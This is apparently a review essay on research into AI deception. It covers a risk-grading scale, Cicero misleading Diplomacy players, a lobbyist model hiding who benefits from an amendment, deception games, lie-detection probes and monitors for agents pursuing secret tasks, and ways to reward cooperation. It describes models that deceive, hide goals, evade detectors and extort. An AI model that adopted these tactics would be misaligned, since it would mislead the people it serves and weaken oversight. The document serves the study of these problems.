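Meta's Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, also received a 2 on every dimension. It played 40 online games with 82 people who had not been explicitly told that an AI was playing, and no message in the games showed that anyone had noticed. It misled them about what it was and sometimes about what it planned to do. Starace and colleagues rate the harm as moderate because the players suffered only lost games and some misplaced trust, and because much of the system would have to be rebuilt for use outside Diplomacy. They describe the players as consenting, which is only partly true, since the players had agreed to play Diplomacy but not to negotiate with a machine.

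Their level 4 includes *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024), a study of lobbying later published as *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2025). One language model, the lobbyist, writes an amendment to a real bill from the US Congress. The amendment has a respectable stated purpose but is meant to benefit a particular company. Another model, the critic, compares four to twelve real companies in pairs and ranks them by how much they would gain. If the true beneficiary ranks first, the critic explains why, and the lobbyist uses the explanation to write a less obvious draft. In one illustration, the lobbyist replaces a reference to cardiovascular disease with one to regenerative medicine, which helps the same heart-treatment company but points to it less clearly.

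Dogra and colleagues tested this on 4,439 pairs of bills and companies. With the largest model in both roles, the critic identified the beneficiary in about 84% of first drafts and 41% of third drafts. The amendments still delivered the hidden benefit 84% of the time, down from 96%. In a sample of 100 cases, human evaluators judged 83% of the planned benefits substantial.

The scores were 4 for principles, 3 for severity, 4 for reversibility, 4 for scale and 3 for vulnerability. Starace and colleagues reason that legislation affects whole populations, that only another act of the legislature can undo it, and that a malicious lobbyist could use the published method unchanged. The reversibility score is debatable, because a law that can be repealed fits the matrix's description of a 3, "difficult to reverse". The other scores would still keep the project at level 4.

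The evidence for such large consequences is weaker than the risk level suggests. Dogra and colleagues tested whether one model could deceive another, and no legislator read the amendments. They also didn't train a model. The lobbyist was an existing chat model working from written instructions and feedback, so restricting the paper would have withheld a method and a dataset but not the underlying ability. The scale rates a project by what it would let someone do, without subtracting what they could already do.

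### Whether a good purpose should lower the grade

Dogra and colleagues meant their lobbying study as a warning, and their published abstract ends by calling for research to uncover such deception and protect against it. The other three projects at levels 3 and 4 also investigated how models mislead or misbehave: Hubinger's and Betley's experiments, and a study by Carson Denison and colleagues on whether models that learn flattery go on to tamper with their own rewards. All four game-playing agents came out at level 1 or 2. The heaviest paperwork would therefore fall on people trying to expose the danger, while a company that trained a better Werewolf player would face much less.

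Starace and colleagues argue that a researcher's intent should not affect the risk level. An ethics board can examine what a researcher plans to do, but it cannot control what readers do with the paper. Biologists already accept this reasoning, since a pathogen keeps its biosafety level even when the laboratory is developing a vaccine. By the same rule, the hidden-role agent's level did not rise even though Australia's Department of Defence helped fund it. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that some risk remains that defensive research may serve as a manual for attackers. They consider publishing attack and defence together, with details removed where necessary, better than suppressing the work or publishing the attack alone.

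This reply is convincing for a method that a stranger could use, and the lobbying study comes close to providing one. But a high grade calls for extra care, not prohibition, and the lobbying study already included part of what level 3 requires, since its critic is a detector. When Dogra and colleagues paired the smallest lobbyist from one family of models with that family's largest critic, the critic caught 86% of first drafts and 71% of third drafts. A critic the same size as the lobbyist caught 45% and 31%.

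However, the scale depends on purpose more than Starace and colleagues say. One of its five principles is doing good, and they fault Betley's experiment because its deceptive mechanism has "no counterbalancing beneficial purpose". They also describe level 1 deception as serving a beneficial purpose. Evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model built to expose a danger does any good, and under the highest-score rule that disagreement might decide the level.

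### A reward can escape the grade

The main difficulty in using DRL to review environments is that it grades deceptive mechanisms, and a game has none until someone puts an agent in it. A new bargaining game that rewarded false promises might therefore not pass the first test, which is whether a system deceives.

The hidden-role game shows how far a reward and a grade can diverge. Its training code rewarded the red player directly for misleading others, and Aitchison and colleagues found that red did not learn to deceive without that reward. A reviewer looking at rewards would probably flag the bonus, but under DRL the project gets level 1, the lowest, because the agent it produces can only walk and shoot. Both judgements are reasonable, since the reviewer is assessing the training incentive and DRL is grading the risk from the resulting agent. The lobbying experiment got level 4, although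 it uses a similar method to the bonus: estimate how suspicious an observer will be, then choose whatever looks more innocent. Aitchison and colleagues also released their environment and model as open source, so other people can attach the same kind of bonus to agents that talk.

Starace and colleagues warn that a scheme covering only deliberately built deceivers would miss deception that emerges by itself. But they concede that their own scheme, DRL, would not have flagged Cicero at the outset, because its developers had designed it to be largely honest and did not expect it to deceive. An evaluator could have graded it only after the 40 games were over. For a project like this, DRL offers a late review, like the one the bird flu papers received in 2012. A reviewer would have had a better chance of seeing the problem by asking beforehand whether Diplomacy punishes players for revealing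 hostile plans.

DRL also grades each project separately. *AI Deception* has a five-level scale that ranks kinds of deception rather than research projects, from a single agent's behaviour up to large-scale covert deception. The survey warns that seemingly harmless deceptive behaviours can add up to threats to whole institutions. Fifty Werewolf agents at DRL level 2 might together teach developers a great deal about training persuasive liars, but no evaluator would have to consider them together.

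### Who did the scoring

Starace and colleagues scored all eight cases themselves, working independently and then comparing results, but they had also designed the scoring scale and picked the cases. Some scores don't match their matrix. For scale of harm, the matrix lists individuals under 1 and small groups under 2, yet they gave the hidden-role agent a 1 because it could operate only in small groups. They gave the Werewolf agent a 2 for foreseen harm to "groups of users in online communities", although the matrix lists communities under 3. A stricter reader could therefore put these two projects at levels 2 and 3, and Xu and colleagues would then have had to develop a detector and a remedy as well as an agent.

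They also graded their own role-playing character, which misled other AI agents mostly through true statements, and gave it a 2 on every dimension. They say the method "transfers directly to any persuasion context" and has no demonstrated defence, which sounds a lot like their description of level 3, where a mechanism is directly transferable and scalable. They keep it at level 2 because the character depends heavily on its game and would need substantial re-engineering to work elsewhere. That is fair, and the measured effect was small. But they gave the lobbying study no credit for its defensive purpose or for having deceived only other models, and the choice between levels 2 and 3 here determines whether they have to provide a detector.

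Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other evaluators might score differently, especially on severity and vulnerability, and that nobody knows by how much. They call for a study in which outsiders with varying expertise grade the same papers.

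## The case for building deception games in the open

Under DRL, a team that built a Werewolf agent would have to keep its sensitive methods out of public code. But most researchers who build deception games for language models publish their code, and often the prompts and game logs as well.

Researchers build these games because models rarely deceive anyone spontaneously in ordinary testing, so they have to create a situation that brings deception out. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) point out in *Among Us* that earlier tests usually checked whether a model would state a falsehood or choose the dishonest one of two options. A game gives the model a goal that deception serves and many turns to build up a story, and the other players can question it. The software records where everyone was, so researchers can check a player's alibi against the facts, which they can seldom do with an ordinary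 conversation. A successful lie also harms nobody if all the players are programs.

O'Gara (2023), in *Hoodwinked*, built an early example. Players controlled by versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 look for a key to escape from a locked house, while one of them secretly tries to kill the others. After each murder the survivors talk and then vote to banish someone. O'Gara compared pairs of killers facing the same opponents, and in 18 of 24 comparisons the voters banished the more advanced one less often. The averages were 36% of games for the more advanced killers and 51% for the less advanced. (The trend was not smooth, since GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on most measures.)

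O'Gara also ran the game without discussion to see what talking changed. When a version of GPT-3 played every role, players who had seen a murder voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion and only 70% with it. The killer apparently talked some of them out of what they had seen. But players who had seen nothing learned so much from the others that the group banished the killer in 55% of games with discussion, up from 33% without it. Talking helped the innocent players overall, which a test that only checked whether the killer lied would not have shown.

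### Werewolf in Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science competition site that Google owns, launched Game Arena in August 2025 with chess and added Werewolf in February 2026. Google's launch announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, argues generally for testing models on games. A model may have seen the answers to a fixed set of questions during training, and once most models score nearly 100%, the questions no longer separate them. A game gets harder as the opponents improve, and its rules determine who won, so scoring doesn't depend on human judges' preferences.

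Kelly also argues that Werewolf is useful for safety research. Because a model plays on both sides, researchers can test how well it detects manipulation as a villager and deceives as a wolf, without the risks of real use. Kelly considers this research fundamental to building agents that protect people against bad actors, but also recommends the game as a test of the communication and negotiation skills that business assistants need. The commercial purpose conflicts slightly with the safety one, because it gives developers a reason to want a high score, and part of the score comes from deceiving villagers.

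Google publishes the game environments and the harnesses, the programs that connect each model to a game and enforce its rules, so outsiders can rerun the matches. This is useful because Kelly calls Game Arena independent, yet Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf at launch.

The ranking depends on who wins, and nobody scores the lies. A plain win rate would be misleading, since the two teams may not have equal chances and each player's result depends on its teammates. *Game Arena* (2026), a September paper on the platform, describes game-theoretic evaluation. Roughly, this means finding an equilibrium, a mix of models from which no side would gain by switching, and calculating how each model would do against that mix. A rating of zero means the model breaks even.

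The February leaderboard gave each model one overall rating. The September paper also breaks that rating down by role, so a reader can see whether a model ranks high because it wins as a wolf or as a villager. After 31,472 games, Gemini 3 Pro was still the strongest player. Gemini 3 Flash gave the best return for a small increase in cost, and Grok 4.1 Fast was the cheapest of the three models the paper identifies as good value. These models date from around the turn of the year, so the ranking is a poor guide to newer ones.

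The breakdown by role is the useful part for a safety researcher, but a high wolf rating is only indirect evidence of skilful lying, because a wolf can also win when the villagers reason badly.

### Rating deception and detection

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had the same difficulty with Among Us, a video game they adapted into a text game. Five crewmates do small tasks around a map, and two impostors pretend to do tasks while killing crewmates. When someone reports a body, the players have three rounds of discussion and then vote to eject a suspect. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting both impostors, and the impostors win by outnumbering the crewmates or lasting 50 steps. The prompts contained only the rules, with no sample lies or suggested personalities.

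Every model receives a "Deception Elo" for its games as an impostor, adapted from the Elo ratings that chess players use. All models start at 1500. Before each game, the impostor's chance of winning is estimated as

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_c - R_i)/400}}$$

where $R_i$ is the impostor's rating and $R_c$ is the crewmates' average rating. Afterwards the impostor's rating changes by $32(S - E)$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1600 who faces crewmates averaging 1500 has an estimated 64% chance, so a win adds about 12 points and a loss costs about 20. A similar "Detection Elo" covers a model's games as a crewmate. Neither rating has a maximum, so the scale won't run out as models improve.

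Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025. Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were much better impostors than the rest, but only about as good as smaller and older models when they played as crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that advances in frontier models were improving deception more than detection.

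Part of that gap may come from the game's team sizes. An impostor is half of its team and a crewmate is a fifth, so a strong model can probably change the result more as an impostor. Crewmates' ratings would then bunch together even if the models differed as much in detecting lies as in deceiving.

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid relying on wins by labelling every statement in 100 games of Werewolf. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players recorded whether they believed it was. In the headline results, wolves deceived in 31% of their turns. When players flagged a statement as deceptive, they were right about 72% of the time, but they judged only 52% of all statements correctly.

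These numbers are less reliable than they look. Speakers labelled 69% of all statements deceptive, so if a player had flagged statements at random, about 69% of those flags would have been correct. Villagers admitted to deception in 107 of 150 statements (71%), almost as often as wolves did in 56 of 74 (76%), apparently because the models counted hedging and cautious omissions as deception. The wolves' 76% is also hard to reconcile with the 31% figure. WOLF is decent evidence that models struggle to tell an honest but guarded player from a liar, but much weaker evidence about how often models lie.

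### Mostly vague, seldom false

A win-based rating and a count of lies can diverge completely. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us with four to eight players, all controlled by Llama 3.2, and sorted the deceptive remarks by type. Equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk that misleads while staying technically true, made up 91.2%. An impostor might say that it had been near the storage room but hadn't really seen what happened. Outright falsehoods made up 2.2% and concealment 0.7%, and the rest were missing or unclassifiable.

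Gemini sorted the remarks. On a sample of 50, it agreed with human coders 86% of the time, more often than the two humans agreed with each other (73%). The percentages are still rough, because the sample was small and telling evasive talk from ordinary vagueness takes judgement.

Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to growing suspicion. But those games probably also contained more talk of every kind. No type of deception predicted who won, so at least for this model, a rating based on wins would reveal little about deception. The result may not hold for stronger models, since Milkowski and Weninger tested only one model, and something presumably explains why the reasoning models in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's games won more often.

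Other models also seem to prefer misleading without false statements. In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) found that outright falsehoods made up at most 9% of the successful deceptive remarks by each of 12 models. Most models relied on influencing the others' judgement or shifting blame. Starace and Soule's role-playing character also fits this pattern.

### When players choose whether to deceive

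The software assigns the roles in Werewolf and Among Us, so a model that lies in these games is playing its assigned role. This tests its capability to deceive. Olson and colleagues also wanted to learn about disposition, so they let the players choose.

A game of LieCraft has five players and three missions. Before each mission, every player secretly decides to cooperate or defect. Cooperators earn points by helping the mission and identifying defectors. Defectors earn points by playing cards that harm the mission, with a bonus if they sabotage it without being caught. Olson and colleagues searched for point values that made both roles worth choosing. They also wrote the game as ten different stories, including a fantasy quest, a hospital allocating care and an insurer deciding claims, because a model that recognises a familiar game might act as players usually do.

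In more than 1,000 games, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%. The story used to present the game could matter as much as the model. Qwen2.5 cooperated 12% of the time in a fantasy story and 95% in one about insurance, while Gemma 3 27B cooperated 85% of the time in the fantasy story but only 12% in one about policing. A model's behavior in an obvious game can therefore overstate or understate its willingness to deceive in a setting that resembles work. This weakens the case for using games to test whether a model is disposed to deceive, though they remain useful for testing whether it can.

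Claude was also the most successful defector and won nearly half of the games in which it defected, although it defected so rarely that this figure is based on few cases. Across the 12 models, those better at identifying defectors were generally better at defecting too. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that deception is improving faster than detection. But if the two skills grow together, training a model to catch liars may also make it better at lying.

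### Lie detectors from game transcripts

Games can also supply examples of lies for training programs that detect deception. Many of these programs are probes, small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on the model Phi-4, using prompts from outside Among Us that told it to be honest or dishonest, and then tested the probes on its play in the game.

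Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 50%. The best of these probes scored 94% for lying and 99% for deception more broadly. However, an impostor's prompt states its role, so a probe could score well by detecting that role rather than deceit. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their detectors might work for an uninteresting reason like this.

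In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used deception games as training data. They ran the games with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's software and included the transcripts in a collection of 163,016 examples. The games belonged to a group of sources that together supplied 18% of the collection. Most of the rest came from existing datasets, with added questions about whether an earlier answer had been honest.

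The test took place outside the games, with AI agents working on computer tasks. Some agents had secret instructions to complete a second task the user had not requested. After each step, the researchers inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They supplied the answer "no", then "yes", and compared the probe's scores for the two answers. The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of tasks and 98.0% on another. The strongest monitors that read only the agents' visible actions reached 97.7% and 97.6%, and cost far more to run.

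The difference was larger under conditions closer to real monitoring. On the largest Qwen model, with the threshold set so that 1% of innocent steps raised an alarm, one probe detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the secret-task steps than an outside monitor did. Even at a 1% false alarm rate, though, an agent that takes 1,000 innocent steps would set off about ten false alarms, and Hollinsworth and colleagues say false positives may be a problem in practice.

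They also tested eight models that developers had trained to hide a goal and deny having it. The probes scored above 90% on five, 81% and 83% on two others, and 63% on the last. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the last model may not have believed it had the goal, in which case its denial was not a lie.

This is a real defensive benefit, but the headline results cover the whole collection, so they don't isolate what the games contributed. Hollinsworth and colleagues also designed the probes to find statements that a model believes are false, not misleading truths. Misleading truths are the larger part of what Milkowski and Weninger found in Among Us, so it would be useful to know how well the probes detect them.

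### The same games can train better liars

An open game is also a training environment. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso list reward signals for "superhuman deceptive capability" among the uses of their software, and compare training models on it to gain-of-function research. Agarwal and colleagues' logs record the other players' suspicion of every statement, so a developer could use them to reward a wolf for statements that arouse little suspicion, much as Aitchison and colleagues' bonus did for movements on a map. Training on social games does improve models' play. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's win rate from 33% to 81% on three games, and from 39% to 54% on three others that it had not practised.

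If models already deceive better than they detect deception, more practice could widen the gap. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's ratings suggest this, and Agarwal and colleagues draw the same conclusion from WOLF. Olson and colleagues' results suggest instead that the two skills improve together, and in Hoodwinked the innocent players gained more from discussion than the killer did. The evidence for a widening gap is mixed, but a model that deceives better can do harm even if detectors improve at the same rate, because many people will talk to it without using a detector.

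Golechha and Garriga-Alonso argue that training on their game is relatively low-risk, because a model trained to deceive there would be no better at economically valuable work and its deception would stay inside the controlled environment. This argument is reasonable for a model that is trained only on Among Us and never released, but much less convincing for a general-purpose model that a developer trains on hundreds of environments, including this one, and then sells as an assistant.

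Olson and colleagues were more cautious. They chose not to build a training framework for LieCraft because they wanted to observe deception without training models to deceive. But they published the game's code, which calculates each player's points. Someone who wanted to train a model on those points would still have to write the training software, though general tools for that are easy to find.

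Defenders of open games have a better argument, that withholding one research group's code would delay a determined developer only slightly while making it much harder for other researchers to find problems like the inconsistent totals in WOLF. The rules of Werewolf and Among Us were public long before language models played them, and players have written plenty of strategy guides. Building a version for language models also takes few resources. Agarwal and colleagues ran their 100 games on a single workstation in about 21 hours of processor time.

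Capable models also deceive without this training. Given only the rules, the models in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's games invented their own lies, and all 12 models in LieCraft chose to defect at least some of the time. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports on many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf in which the evil players know their teammates from the start. The models improvised bluffs and carried out secret schemes together, and the good players sometimes exposed them through reasoning. Patel knows of no other benchmark that shows these abilities so clearly.

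This reply works best for the rules and the game code, which a competent programmer could recreate. It is weaker for transcripts of the most skilful liars, because a small model can imitate moves it would not have found on its own. It is also weaker for lie detectors, because a developer could reward a model for lies the detector misses. Hollinsworth and colleagues released their transcripts and probes, and hope others will add to the collection. Sharing such material only with people who work on detection would reduce the danger, but fewer outsiders could check the results.

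## The case for changing what environments reward

Restricting or publishing a deception game doesn't change its scoring. Many researchers in cooperative AI, the study of how people and AI systems can make each other better off, would rather change the scoring so that honest cooperation wins.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argued that AI research had concentrated on the intelligence of individual systems and should pay more attention to how well groups solve problems together. AI agents will act for particular people and affect others, as a self-driving car does when it crosses a busy lane. Because these people's interests partly conflict, researchers have to study trust, deception and commitment as well as teamwork. Dafoe and colleagues therefore wanted training environments where agents need cooperative skills to succeed and researchers can measure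 those skills.

Such environments are still a small part of AI testing. In April 2026, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al.) found that only two of the hundreds of benchmarks on three popular leaderboards involved multi-agent systems.

### Skills that work both ways

An agent can also use most cooperative skills against its partners. Suppose two agents are dividing hats and books, and neither gets anything unless they agree. If one understands that the other wants only hats, it can offer the hats, keep the books, and leave both satisfied. It can also hold back the hats until the other gives up nearly everything else.

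Persuasion can also be used to help or to exploit. A village elder who convinces a neighbouring village that raiders are coming may bring about an alliance that protects both, but the elder could also exaggerate the danger and demand payment for protection. Commitment matters in one of Dafoe and colleagues' traffic examples, where a driver will make room for another only if the other driver commits to moving on rather than staying in the lane. But an agent that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat, such as blocking the lane until somebody pays.

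The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of its online course, adds punishment to these skills, since social norms collapse if nobody can penalise those who break them. According to the course, essentially every capability that gives an agent influence over others is dual-use. It recommends differential technology development, or developing protective technologies early and delaying those that add risk. The usual example is that fewer people would have died on the roads if seat belts had come before fast cars.

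According to the course, nobody yet has a clear answer to what this would mean for cooperative AI. It advises researchers to consult safety-minded colleagues before starting or publishing risky work. The Foundation's guidance for grant applicants, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, favours measures that separate desirable uses of a skill from undesirable ones. It also invites research into how far developers can advance the beneficial skills separately, so even a funder of this work treats the work's central premise as an open question.

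Dafoe and colleagues suggest that some skills may help cooperation more than coercion. One is sending free, non-binding messages, since an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. Another is making contracts that bind several parties, rather than one-sided commitments.

They also expect large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train remain evenly matched. This argument depends heavily on the gains being widely shared. If a company's sales agent becomes more persuasive but its customers don't become harder to persuade, the company gains an advantage over them.

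### Changing the payoffs

The most direct way to redesign a game is to change what it pays for. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, did this with Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player privately knows what each item is worth to it. They exchange messages and then submit proposals, and both get zero if the proposals don't match. If the first player's items are worth $X$ to it and the second player's are worth $Y$ to the second, the first player's reward is

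$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y$$

and the second player's is the reverse. Suppose the items are worth 8 and 4 points. With $\lambda = 0$, the ordinary mixed-motive game, the players receive 8 and 4. With $\lambda = 1$ they both receive 12, so the game is fully cooperative. With $\lambda = -1$ they receive 4 and −4, so it is fully competitive.

Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, already an old model, through self-play, in which it played against copies of itself. They ran up to ten rounds of 500 games, and after each round they fine-tuned the model on the conversations with above-average scores. They also had 60 people play with models trained on the mixed and cooperative objectives.

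| Objective | Score with a copy of itself | Score with people | Inconsistent messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.4 to 5.8 | 0.8 to 4.9 | 27% to 6% |
| Cooperative ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.7 to 12.1 | 4.6 to 11.6 | 24% to 4% |

The cooperative scores are higher partly because they add both players' points. With competitive training, the model learned to reach agreements with copies of itself but did not improve against GPT-4, and in early trials it routinely failed to reach agreements with people.

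These results don't show that a cooperative reward makes a model more honest than a mixed one does. Inconsistent messages fell about as much under both, perhaps because both objectives give no reward without a deal, and false claims can prevent deals. "Inconsistent" covered impossible offers and broken agreements as well as lies about an item's value. Liao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model following the rules and making fewer things up. It reached agreement in 6.8% of games before training and over 90% afterwards, which accounted for nearly all of the increase in scores. A 2017 experiment on the same game found that self-play increased lying, so the payoffs alone don't determine the result.

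*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect of the objective in a game called Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins over several rounds. Each gets a secret rock, paper or scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both say how many coins they want. If both demand all ten, they get five each, which averages 27.5 points per player. If they tell the truth about their hands and give all the coins to the player with the winning hand, the average is 50.

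Agents trained by reinforcement learning on their own points averaged 27.5 when they played each other, while agents trained on the two players' combined points averaged 49.9. The selfish agents generally told the truth about their hands and then demanded every coin, so their reward had not taught them to lie. But a selfish agent did learn to mislead when Piche and colleagues trained it against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model set to think only briefly. The agent sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and gave up coins, although Dafoe and colleagues had assumed an agent would ignore such a message.

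### A kinder Diplomacy

Designers can also rewrite the rules of an existing game. In ordinary Diplomacy, seven powers fight over supply centres, and the first to hold 18 wins. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, made three changes:

- each winter, a player earns one welfare point for every supply centre it holds beyond its number of military units;
- the game ends after a fixed number of years;
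- each player tries to collect as many points as possible, and there is no winner.

A country with five centres and two units earns three points that year, and would earn five if it disbanded both units. All the countries can therefore score well at once, as long as none of them invades a neighbour that has disarmed.

Mukobi and colleagues chose these rules to satisfy criteria that would also suit other games. All players should be able to gain by working together, and doing so should be rational. Skilled play should depend more on cooperation among everyone than on betrayal or secret alliances. Players should prefer different good outcomes, so that they have to negotiate.

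When language models played both versions, they captured far fewer centres from one another under the new rules. This is reasonable evidence that the rules reduce conflict, though Mukobi and colleagues ran just five games per condition. It is only indirect evidence about deception, because they counted invasions rather than lies. They prompted the models but did not train them, so the experiment doesn't show what habits the new rules would teach.

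### Adding reputation and enforceable agreements

A designer can keep the original payoffs and add an institution. Tewolde and colleagues compared several such institutions in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their version of that game, two players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator 0. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

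A contract can reverse this. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects alone must give 2 points to the other player. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 3 − 2 = 1, and cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, defecting earns 1, and cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2. A selfish player should now cooperate in both cases.

Tewolde and colleagues told six language models to maximise their own points. They measured the result on a scale where 0% is what the players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates:

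| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| The plain game, played once | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a full history of who did what to whom | 23% |
| New partners each round, with only each partner's own record | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

The players proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. In theory, every arrangement except the plain game can sustain full cooperation among rational players, so the weak results for reputation are surprising. Oddly, the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record.

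Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned most. The plain game fell to 2% because users abandoned the more cooperative models, while repetition, mediation and contracts all rose to 99% or more. Changing the game therefore has an advantage over instructing models to be nice, since competition would tend to remove nice models from the plain game. But contracts need somebody to enforce them, and many real dealings have no enforcer or no suitable way to compensate the other side.

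### Choosing the partners and the order

An agent's training partners also affect whether it learns to cooperate. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small agents at Google on 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs with randomly chosen strategies, and had to work out from the moves which kind of partner it had. Agents trained with this mix came to cooperate with each other. Agents that met only other learners ended up defecting, as did agents that were told who their partner was.

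Training with varied partners taught an agent to adapt during a game, but an adaptable agent is open to extortion. Its partner can cooperate just often enough to keep it cooperating, and exploit it the rest of the time. When Weis and colleagues trained two agents together that had both learned to extort, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues had warned that cooperative and coercive skills might be hard to train separately, and in this experiment cooperation developed from extortion.

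The order of the games may also matter. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested a sequence that began with short Prisoner's Dilemmas, where defecting is sensible. A more obvious plan would begin with games where everyone wants the same outcome and move on to those where cheating is tempting. Their sequence ended with a longer game in which four players contributed to a shared pot and could pay to punish each other. Between games, another model wrote lessons for the players to read.

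Players who went through the full sequence earned 27.4% less in the last game than players who started with that game. Many had concluded that betrayal was inevitable and defected from the first round. Players who went through the same sequence with bland advice earned more than either group, so the loss came more from the lessons than from the games. Madmoun and Lahlou did not adjust the models themselves or test a sequence that started with easy cooperation. The plan therefore remains plausible but untested, though their results suggest that a bad start can do harm.

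The researchers also tested letting models send messages. In Stag Hunt, a game where everyone does best if all cooperate but a lone cooperator loses out, letting four different models send one word each raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. In the shared-pot game, the effect depended on the payoffs. When the game multiplied contributions by 1.6, messages raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71% but cut average earnings from 184 to 128 tokens, because other players took advantage of those who announced good intentions. When it multiplied them by 4, everyone contributed and earnings rose slightly. A designer who adds messages may therefore have to change the payoffs too.

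### Testing agents among strangers

An agent may cooperate only with partners it knows. Melting Pot, a collection of small simulated worlds, tests for this by placing trained agents among unfamiliar ones. The protocol in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) lets agents practise in a world beforehand, but not in the social situations used for the test. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced Melting Pot with about 85 scenarios, concludes that agents in these worlds seem to need to understand deception as well as trust and forgiveness.

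A high score in Melting Pot is not always a sign of cooperation. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed a contest in which 23 teams entered agents to be tested on 51 unseen scenarios. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that did not call for cooperative skills, and some lower-scoring agents had stronger cooperative abilities. The winning team had written fixed rules for particular worlds. Developers who choose models by such a score may be selecting for skill at the contest rather than for cooperation.

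The Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored a similar contest for language models in 2024, using a text simulation called Concordia. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The five scenarios included haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends and forming an alliance against raiders. Copies of the tested agent made up most of the group in some runs, while in others a single copy joined unfamiliar agents. All 25 teams used the same small model and could change only the software around it.

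The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline. Several entrants said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests they had tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios. The low scores are a poor guide to current models because the model used had only 9 billion parameters.

Persuasiveness was the main ability that separated the best agents from the baseline. That makes sense when someone has to talk a group into working together, but it means a contest designed to reward cooperation also rewarded one of the skills most useful for manipulation.

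### Would the cooperation last?

Cooperative play in a game may be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere, as the Cooperative AI Foundation itself warns. The games are far simpler than real dealings, and the famous ones are probably in models' training data. Small changes in wording can alter models' choices, as they did in LieCraft. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, or may look cooperative only because it is bad at pursuing its own goals. This last concern is probably weaker now, because the recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested almost always defected in the plain games and gave their reasons.

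The Foundation proposes using many different tasks to test separate properties, such as whether an agent keeps promises when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, or how easily others can exploit it. Researchers could then predict how a group of agents will behave and check the prediction in whole games. This should make it harder for a model to pass by recognising one familiar game, but the approach still depends on choosing the right properties.

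Why an agent cooperates also matters. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) distinguishes agents that cooperate because it benefits them from agents that value the other's welfare, and recommends experiments in which these motives would lead to different behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues' comparison comes close to such an experiment. Their models cooperated when repetition or a contract made it worthwhile and mostly stopped when nothing did, which looks like self-interest. However, the models had been instructed to be selfish, so we can't infer how they would behave by default. Agents like these would need similar incentives wherever people used them, because their cooperation in the game would not carry over by itself.

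### When cooperation becomes collusion

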